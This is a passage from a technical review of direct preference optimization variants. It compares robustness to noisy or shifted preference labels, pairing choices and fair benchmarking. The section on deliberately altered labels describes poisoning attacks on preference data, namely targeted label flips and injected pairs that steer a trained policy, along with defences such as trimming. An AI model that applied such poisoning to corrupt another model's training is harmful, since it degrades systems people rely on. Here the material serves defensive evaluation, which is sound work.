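Standard DPO gives the first pair the most weight, while Dr. DPO gives it almost none. Dr. DPO's weighting helps if the label is wrong, but a difficult pair with a correct label also has a high loss. If a policy strongly prefers a fluent wrong proof to a clumsy correct one, the first row could describe the most important pair for it to learn from. The alignment potential measure of Huang, Wu and colleagues would give such a pair priority if its quality gap were large.

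Wu and colleagues' results on Anthropic's data favour discounting:

| Method | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, 40% reversed | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63% | 55.23% | 54.36% | 49.00% |
| Conservative DPO | 63.48% | 55.31% | 51.46% | 45.68% |
| Robust DPO | 64.37% | 57.11% | 52.15% | 53.54% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22% | 58.83% | 56.67% | 61.65% |

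In the last row, Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points when 40% of the labels were reversed, even though its accuracy fell by seven. Random reversals can't add information about what people prefer, so the rise must have another cause, such as chance or less overfitting. This makes the win rates weaker evidence than the accuracies.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) object in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that a pair with a high loss may be hard rather than mislabelled, and one of their experiments supports this. With 30% of labels reversed at random, a small model trained with Dr. DPO ended up about twice as far from the policy that correct labels would have produced as one trained with standard DPO. The model had only 384 adjustable weights for 160,000 pairs, so it couldn't memorise individual wrong labels. Discounting high-loss pairs may help mainly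 when a large network would otherwise memorise wrong labels, but neither group tested this explanation.

### When the preferences themselves change

DPO learns the average preference of the people who labelled the data. If 70% of them prefer short answers and 30% prefer detailed ones, it learns to favour short answers, with a margin of about 0.85. If most later users want detail, the model will favour the answers they like less, even though every labeller answered honestly. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this mismatch preference distribution shift and trains the policy for the worst case within a set of possible preference distributions.

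KLDPO, a version of distributionally robust DPO, gives more weight to pairs with a high loss because they may represent a minority whose preferences will matter later. Dr. DPO gives such pairs less weight because they may be errors. The loss alone isn't enough to tell whether a pair is mislabelled or reflects a minority preference.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, leave the prompts and responses as they are and consider only uncertainty in the preference. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate *q* of the probability that the first response is better, from repeated judgements or reward scores for example. It then trains on the worst plausible probability:

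$$\hat p=q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

The probability moves in whichever direction raises the loss, and ρ sets how far it can move. It has to stay between 0 and 1. Unless that limit restricts the move, this amounts to adding √(ρ*q*(1 − *q*)) times the absolute value of the margin to the loss. The penalty is strongest for preferences near 50%.

With ρ = 0.1 and *q* = 0.7, the plausible range is about 0.56 to 0.84, and the best margin falls from 0.85 to 0.22. With *q* = 0.6, the range includes 0.5, so the best margin is zero and the model learns no preference from the pair. If the data contain only yes-or-no labels, *q* is always 0 or 1, so the penalty is zero and DPO-PRO is the same as standard DPO unless the developer softens the labels first.

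To simulate a shift, Kim and colleagues treated a reward model's preferences as the true ones and mixed them with their opposites for training. With 30% noise, a response that should be preferred 100% of the time is preferred 70% of the time. At 60% noise this falls to 40%, so the training data favour the worse response. The table shows results for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback. GPT-4o mini compared the model's answers with the chosen responses, and the reward model also scored the answers.

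| Method | Win rate, no noise | 30% | 60% | Reward, no noise | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% | 898 | 754 | 419 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% | 924 | 713 | 447 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% | 913 | 695 | 500 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% | 781 | 656 | 499 |

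DPO-PRO did slightly worse than the baselines at low noise and better at high noise. Kim and colleagues first wrote that it led on the reward measures at every noise level, but their figures for 30% noise contradict this. They corrected the claim in a second paper, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025).

Its advantage at 60% noise probably comes from learning less. With ρ = 0.1, the best margin is zero for any *q* between about 0.35 and 0.65. At 60% noise every pair's *q* is in that range, so in theory the policy should stay close to the SFT model. Nearly the same is true with ρ = 0.03, and the two settings have almost identical rewards. Learning little from mostly reversed labels is sensible, but a developer who knew that most labels were wrong would do better to reverse the labels.

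The simulation also spreads the change evenly over all pairs. A real shift would probably affect some topics or groups of users more than others, so these figures are only a rough guide to how DPO performs under a real shift.

The second paper tests DPO-PRO on a practical task, in which a model writes rules for deciding which mothers in a health programme should get a call from a health worker. When the outputs were measured against rules written by people, all four DPO-PRO versions beat DPO and Dr. DPO, both with no added noise and with 30% added noise. Win rates from a judge model were mixed. Measured against the human-written rules, every trained model did better with added noise than without it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the noise may have reduced overfitting to labels that were already unreliable.

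### Deliberately altered labels

Reversing labels chosen to do damage can cause more harm than reversing the same number at random. Yang and colleagues compared the two on 160,000 pairs of Reddit comments, reversing 30% of the labels in each case. One attack concentrated on the pairs whose labels have the most influence on training, and another was meant to steer the policy towards a particular target. The models were log-linear, like the policies in Chowdhury and colleagues' theory.

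In such a model, reversing a label shifts the pair's gradient by a fixed amount, which grows with the difference between the two responses' features. The defences use this fact without trying to identify the altered labels. Trimming removes the most influential pairs, up to the number of labels the developer thinks may be wrong, while soft trimming only reduces their weight. Either can be combined with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

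The table shows the KL divergence between each policy and the one that standard DPO learned from the original labels, calculated over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Lower is better, though KL divergence doesn't directly measure the quality of the answers. WDPO, the other version of the worst-case method for preference shift, penalises losses that are sensitive to small changes in the responses' features.

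| Method | Original labels | Random errors | Influential pairs | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
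| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft trimming with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

The targeted attack moved standard DPO seven times as far as random errors did. Robust DPO was the best method against random errors and the worst against the targeted attack, even though the researchers gave it the correct error rate both times. Its correction depends on errors being independent of the pairs' content. Dr. DPO did almost as badly against the targeted attack. Yang and colleagues explain that once a model has fitted the altered labels, correct labels that contradict them have a high loss, so Dr. DPO gives those correct labels less weight.

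The zeros for trimming and robust DPO in the first column apply when the developer knows the labels are sound. When the researchers configured the defences for 30% altered labels but used the original data, trimming ended at 0.018 because it discarded useful pairs. Soft trimming kept every pair but gave some of the useful ones less weight, and ended at 0.007.

Trimming also did well against the attack on influential pairs because it removes exactly the pairs that this attack alters. The targeted attack was harder to defend against because trimming removed only 42% of the altered pairs, and trimming alone did worse than no defence. Most of the improvement against this attack came from the penalty, which lowered DPO's distance from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding trimming lowered it only slightly further, to 0.118. WDPO and KLDPO did slightly better, but their distances were about 0.1 with every set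 of labels, including the original ones.

Defending against a weak or absent attack can therefore do more harm than good. In smaller experiments on three datasets, including UltraFeedback and Anthropic's data, the defences with a penalty did better than standard DPO when a targeted attack altered 20% or 30% of the labels, but worse when it altered 5%. Experiments with a small neural network gave similar results, but none of the experiments involved attacking or defending a full language model.

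These attacks change existing labels, but an attacker could instead add new pairs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites an earlier theoretical result that the number of added pairs needed to mislead training grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Collecting additional trustworthy pairs should therefore offer some protection.

### How the choice of pairs affects the risk

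Pairs with a large quality gap should have fewer wrong labels. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they pick the worse response 38% of the time when the true gap is 0.5, and 12% of the time when it is 2. These rates are calculated from the formula, not measured. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only film reviews whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 to get clean labels, but they didn't test how the error rate depends on the gap.

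The argument is weaker when one judge both measures the gap and assigns the label, because a large mistake by the judge can produce a large gap. Taking the highest-scoring of many responses makes this more likely, since it favours answers that the judge overrates. The wrong labels that remain may also do more damage when the two responses are very different. This happened in the log-linear models, though Yang and colleagues measured differences in features, not quality.

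Generating new pairs during training doesn't remove label errors either. Kim and colleagues argue that it keeps the responses up to date but leaves the preferences as uncertain as before, and that labels from judge models may not match what people want. They didn't measure either effect.

A judge's errors are often systematic. Suppose a judge always picks the longer response, and the longer one is better in 80% of pairs. The judge is wrong in 20% of pairs overall, but in every pair where the shorter response is better. Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 matches the overall error rate but still fails, because pairs of that kind have no correct labels to cancel the wrong ones. In the earlier example, its loss on such a pair would always be 0.954 instead of averaging 0.554. Labels based on model size have the same weakness, since their errors are also systematic.

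Dr. DPO could make a systematic error worse. A preference for length is easy to learn, like the style differences in Wang and colleagues' safety pairs, so pairs mislabelled in favour of long answers would soon have a low loss. Correctly labelled pairs that favour short answers would have a high loss, and Dr. DPO would give them less weight. DPO-PRO offers little help if the judge is confident, because its penalty shrinks as *q* approaches 0 or 1.

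None of these studies tested the corrections on labels from a biased judge. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who altered labels in a pattern and found that robust DPO and Dr. DPO failed. A developer can look for systematic errors by having people, or a judge with different biases, relabel a sample of the pairs. Two judges that both favour long answers could agree on a wrong label, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the label is correct.

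## Do the variants beat standard DPO in fair comparisons?

Most of the evidence for a variant comes from the people who invented it, and each group trains its own DPO baseline. In the experiments already described, standard DPO gave Llama 3 8B Instruct length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates ranging from 27.7% to 48.1% when trained on different responses and labels. That 20-point range is larger than nearly every gain reported in a method paper, so a variant's score means little without a DPO baseline trained under the same conditions.

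### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should start from the same model and use the same prompts, the same number of pairs and the same budget for generating responses. With 400 samples per prompt, Xiao and colleagues' pairing rule did 3.9 points better than their five-sample baseline, but 7.1 points better than best-against-worst pairing of the same 400 samples. The second comparison isolates the effect of the pairing rule, while the first also includes the effect of 80 times as much sampling.

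A poorly tuned DPO baseline can also make a variant look better than it is. In the RPO experiments, lowering DPO's β from 0.8 to 0.1 raised its win rate on Mistral by 13.7 points, more than twice RPO's lead over the best DPO result. A new method that only matched DPO at β = 0.1 would therefore have looked like a large improvement over DPO at β = 0.8.

A subtler bias arises when one method is tuned over more settings than another. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists three values of β for tuning DPO, but 24 combinations of two settings for SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model. Suppose all these settings are equally good, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of three scores will be about 0.8 points too high and the best of 24 about 1.9 points too high, so the method with more settings will appear about 1.1 points ahead even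 though it is no better.

Repeated training runs help show how much of a difference is luck. Even if training had no randomness, a win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval 2 would have a standard error of up to 1.8 points because the benchmark has a limited number of prompts.

### Judges and answer length

A judge's random errors usually make real differences look smaller. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a model that deserves to win 80% of comparisons appears to win only 62%. Consistent biases are more dangerous because a variant that moves a model towards the judge's favourite style will score higher even if its answers are no better.

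The length-controlled win rate corrects for only one such bias, the preference for longer answers, and not always well enough. *RLHF roundup*, from the language-model newsletter Interconnects, describes PPO-trained models that scored highly on this measure but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

The correction can also decide whether a variant has any advantage at all, as the results for SimPO and ξ-DPO show. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, replaces DPO's log-ratio with the average log-probability per token, *a*, and requires a minimum margin γ:

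$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\right),\qquad a_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Fan and colleagues argue that β and γ are hard to tune together, because changing β also changes the effect of a fixed γ. ξ-DPO replaces both with a single target, ξ, for the ratio

$$\frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. If the chosen response averages −0.5 per token and the rejected one −0.7, the ratio is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. The loss is the square of the shortfall from ξ, and a pair that has passed the target has almost no further effect. To set ξ, a developer calculates the ratio for every pair under the starting model and takes a high percentile: the 95th if a strong reward model labelled the data, or the 99.9th if a weaker one did.

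The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates. The two Llama rows use the same starting model, but a stronger reward model labelled the pairs used in the second.

| Model | DPO, length-controlled | SimPO | ξ-DPO | DPO, raw | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.2% | 43.8% | 47.1% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, stronger labeller | 51.9% | 55.6% | 57.5% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
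| Gemma 2 9B | 70.4% | 72.4% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3% | 30.2% | 33.2% | 17.9% | 32.1% | 36.5% |

With the length correction, ξ-DPO leads DPO by 5.0 to 12.9 points. Without it, the scores within each of the first three rows differ by no more than one point, and SimPO is slightly behind DPO in all three. OTPO showed the same pattern. Giving equally appealing answers in fewer words is a real improvement, but the size of the length-corrected gain depends on a regression estimate of how strongly the judge favours longer answers.

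Mistral is the exception, with a large gain on both measures. DPO barely improved this model, which scored 19.0% before training. He, Zhou and colleagues raised another version of Mistral 7B from 13.7% to 32.6% with a well-chosen β. The DPO baseline may therefore be weak here, though the data also differed.

ξ-DPO is less robust than its simple rule suggests. On the relabelled Llama data, using the 99.9th percentile instead of the 95th lowered the length-controlled win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the untrained model's. Fan and colleagues saw repetitive text at that setting. They also tested the method on writing database queries, where a program checks the result. ξ-DPO got 69.0% right and SimPO 68.7%, so the difference nearly disappeared without a judge. They give no DPO result for that task.

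### Many losses on the same pairs

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran the most controlled comparison of losses, testing DPO and 19 alternatives in the same training code. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct five times with each method on pairs of the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and measured accuracy on the test problems.

If the 19 comparisons were independent and every alternative were exactly as good as DPO, there would be a 62% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold by luck. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by 19 and requiring a p-value below 0.0026.

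The table shows eight of the 20 methods. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with the squared difference between the margin and a fixed target.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Difference from DPO | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.6 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.8 | 0.061 |
| Robust DPO | 50.9% | +1.1 | 2.1 | 0.44 |
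| Conservative DPO | 50.7% | +1.0 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 2.1 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | 2.3 | – |
| β-DPO | 45.8% | −4.0 | 4.3 | 0.11 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | 2.1 | below 0.0001 |

No method was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point and that developers can safely use standard DPO.

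With five runs, if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, a variant needs a true lead of about seven points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold. Li's claim that five runs are enough to detect a one-point difference is therefore far too optimistic. ORPO's gain has an uncorrected 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. The gain may well be real, particularly as plain SFT on the dataset's solutions also beat DPO at this size.

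The five runs may not be independent either. Li found that a bug had fed the data to the models in the same order regardless of the random seed. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with the same training loss, which is hard to reconcile with the different accuracies in the results. Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods three times each. In these new runs, IPO's worst result beat DPO's best by 2.4 points.

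SimPO's poor result is weak evidence about the method. Li reports using each method's published default settings, but gave SimPO a β of 0.1, while the search range in Fan and colleagues' paper starts at 2. SimPO needs a larger β than DPO because it averages log-probabilities over tokens, which makes the differences between responses much smaller. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the margin reaches its target γ only when the chosen response's tokens are on average about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's. With β = 2, a ratio of about 1.3 is enough. At the lower setting, each pair's weight in the gradient hardly falls during training. The unlikelihood training that Rafailov and colleagues tested has the same flaw.

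SimPO scored highest in the same setting at 7 billion parameters. The strict score requires the answer in the expected format, while the lenient score can use a number from anywhere in the response.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

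Li describes this as a complete reversal of the ranking with scale. But on the lenient score, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth, so SimPO's lead at 7B depends on how the program reads the answers. The lead is also only 26 problems, and the bug made the repeated 7B runs identical, so each score in effect comes from a single run. Li also trained only a small set of added weights in the 7B models, but all the weights in the 1.5B models. Li found that this made little difference at 3B but couldn't test it at 7B.

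The methods also differed less on tasks they weren't trained on. Among five of the methods at 1.5B parameters, including a reinforcement learning method, the gap between best and worst was 19.3 points on GSM8K, the training task, but only 0.5 points on MATH. A method that does better on one benchmark may therefore have no advantage on a closely related one.

Since every preference method used the same pairs, the experiment compares losses and weights but not ways of forming pairs. It is also a poor test of conservative and robust DPO, because nobody reversed any labels and the training problems have known answers.

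### Equal tuning for each algorithm

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, dealt with the tuning problem by giving 17 algorithms the same amount of tuning. For each algorithm, they tried 27 combinations of settings (three values for each of three settings), and the study included more than 3,500 training runs. They tested the algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A 7-billion-parameter judge then compared each trained model with the starting model on 200 prompts.

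DPO won 69% of comparisons on both summaries and Anthropic's data. IPO also won 69% on summaries but only 51% on Anthropic's data. KTO won 57% on summaries and 59% on Anthropic's data, while Liu, Zhao and colleagues' rejection sampling won 61% and 66%. Only GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, had a higher win rate than DPO on either task, with 75% on summaries.

With 200 prompts, two algorithms have to differ by about nine points before chance is an unlikely explanation. KTO's deficit is larger than that on both tasks, while rejection sampling's is smaller on both. Spangher and colleagues also put the judge's accuracy at only 70%.

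Unlike standard DPO, their version collects new preferences during training, so it already has the fresh, on-policy pairs that rejection sampling is meant to supply. The result suggests that rejection sampling adds little to DPO with fresh pairs, but leaves open whether rejection sampling beats DPO trained on a fixed dataset.

### The same loss on different data

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite experiment in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, keeping DPO fixed and changing the dataset. They trained eight models on each of five open datasets with a length-normalised DPO loss, keeping each model's settings the same across datasets. The table shows the average over 14 benchmarks for the two main models, which had both been through the same SFT.

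| Training data | Approximate size | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,700 prompts | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 prompts | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mixture | 44,000 pairs | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix | 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

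The choice among the five existing datasets changed the average by 3.8 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. Dataset size may explain part of this, because each model was trained for one pass over each dataset, and TuluDPO has about 25 times as many pairs as HelpSteer2.

To find out how the datasets differed, Djuhera and colleagues scored every response with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the response labelled as preferred got the lower score in 20–30% of pairs. Removing those pairs raised the average by 0.5 to 1.5 points in all ten combinations of dataset and model, despite leaving less training data. This can help even if the reward model is sometimes wrong, since many of the removed pairs were probably near ties.

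On a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, they found that this filter, which removes pairs with disputed labels, raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with the largest quality gaps lowered it by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. This fits the view that a large gap helps mainly because the label is more likely to be right.

Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix from all five datasets by keeping pairs with a clear prompt, a label that matched the reward model's ranking and a chosen response with a fairly high score, then removing duplicates. The remaining 170,000 pairs did only slightly better than TuluDPO on Llama and were weaker in coding and instruction-following. The researchers then added 17,000 pairs, mainly in mathematics and coding, and 3,000 for instruction-following.

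The final mixture beat TuluDPO on all eight models with 30% fewer pairs, so its advantage doesn't come from size. But Djuhera and colleagues chose the additions after seeing where the first version did badly, then measured the result on the same benchmarks. The gain was 2.1 and 2.5 points on the two models they had used to choose the additions, and 1.1 to 1.9 points on the other six. Another developer could probably expect a gain closer to the smaller figures.

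Fan and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison of data and loss. Training Llama 3 8B on pairs from the stronger labeller raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 11.7 points and those of all eight other methods by 3.1 to 12.1 points. The best alternative loss beat DPO by 6.9 points on the weaker labeller's pairs and 6.8 on the stronger labeller's. Better labels therefore helped more than a better loss, though a stronger reward model's preferences may also be closer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

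### The variants side by side

The table lists the main variants' reported gains, in percentage points over the DPO baseline in the same experiment. "AlpacaEval 2" means the length-controlled win rate. Where the fifth column lists models or tasks instead of training runs, it shows whether a gain recurs across them, but not how much it varies by chance. A dash in the last column means no outside test is known.

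| Variant | What it changes | Test | Gain over DPO | Repeated runs or settings | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Which samples form pairs | Judge's win rate | +4.2, +17.0 | Two tasks | Spangher and colleagues: 8 and 3 points below online DPO |
| Edited pairs (BMC data) | Chosen response edits the rejected one | AlpacaEval 2 | +3.5, +4.6 | Two models | – |
| Half on-policy, half off-policy | Who writes the responses | AlpacaEval 2 | +1.5 to +6.4 | Two models, two datasets | Pan and colleagues: up to +4.9 from a 10% share |
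| Smaller models' failures | Who writes the rejected response | Programming | +0.8 to +3.9 | 18 model combinations | – |
| Avoiding the worst sample | Which samples form pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | +7.1 with 400 samples | Four models | – |
| DCRM | Which samples form pairs | AlpacaEval | 0 to +2.0 | Two models | – |
| DivPO | Favours unusual good responses | Variety of invented people | +45.6 | Three tasks | – |
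| Labels from model size | Who writes both responses | 11 benchmarks | +0.4 over judge-labelled data | Two students | Curci and colleagues: worse than judge-labelled data |
| RPO | Compares across prompts | Judge's win rate | +5.1 to +9.4 | Three models, no repeated runs | – |
| JPO | Labels comparisons across prompts | Judge's win rate | +3.3, +5.2 | Three runs | – |
| KTO | Needs no pairs | GSM8K | +13.5 | Several models | Li: +0.7; Spangher and colleagues: −12, −10 |
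| WPO | Weight on each pair | AlpacaEval 2 | +1.6 to +5.6 | Five runs | *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling*: consistent gains |
| β-DPO | β for each batch | AlpacaEval 2 | +2.6, +3.0 | Two models | Li: −4.0, not significant |
| SP²DPO | β for each pair | AlpacaEval 2 | −1.3 to +1.1 | Four models | – |
| DPO-PoP | Required margin for each pair | AlpacaEval 2 | +2.5, +3.4 | Six runs | – |
| OTPO | Weight on each token | AlpacaEval 2 | +0.5 to +5.3 | Four combinations | – |
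| Filtered DPO | Drops outgrown pairs | Win rate over SFT model | +5.3, +8.5 | Two tasks | – |
| Robust DPO | Corrects for label errors | Win rate over SFT model | +5.4 | Four error rates | Wu and colleagues: −2.2; Li: +1.1, not significant |
| Dr. DPO | Discounts high-loss pairs | Judge's win rate | +2.3; +12.7 with 40% of labels reversed | Two noise levels | Kim, Verma and colleagues: +1.1; −1.5 with 60% noise |
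| SimPO | Removes the reference model | AlpacaEval 2 | +2.0 to +9.9 | Four set-ups | Li: −11.5 at 1.5B, +2.0 at 7B |
| ξ-DPO | Replaces SimPO's two settings | AlpacaEval 2 | +5.0 to +12.9 | Four set-ups | – |
| UltraMix | Filters and mixes datasets | 14 benchmarks | +1.1 to +2.5 over TuluDPO | Eight models | – |

These figures can't be used to rank the variants. A four-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 isn't comparable to a four-point gain on GSM8K, and a gain over a weak baseline is easier to get than the same gain over a strong one. The "standard DPO" baseline also trains on different data from row to row, either a fixed public dataset, the best and worst of a model's samples, or pairs collected during training.

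As the last column shows, KTO's large gain on GSM8K almost vanished in Li's experiment on the same benchmark, and β-DPO and robust DPO also did worse when other researchers tested them. These tests aren't exact replications, so different models and settings may explain the weaker results. WPO has the best support because the original paper reports repeated runs and another paper found consistent gains.

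Changing the data has produced larger effects than changing the loss, but mostly when good data replaced poor data. Fan and colleagues gained 11.7 points by using a stronger labeller, and Pan and colleagues gained 10.7 points by improving the chosen responses. Once the responses and labels are sound, the choice of pairing rule usually changes results by only a few points, about as much as the gains claimed for new losses. Nobody has yet tested pairing rules as Li tested losses. Such a test would apply many rules to one pool of scored responses, with several training runs for each.
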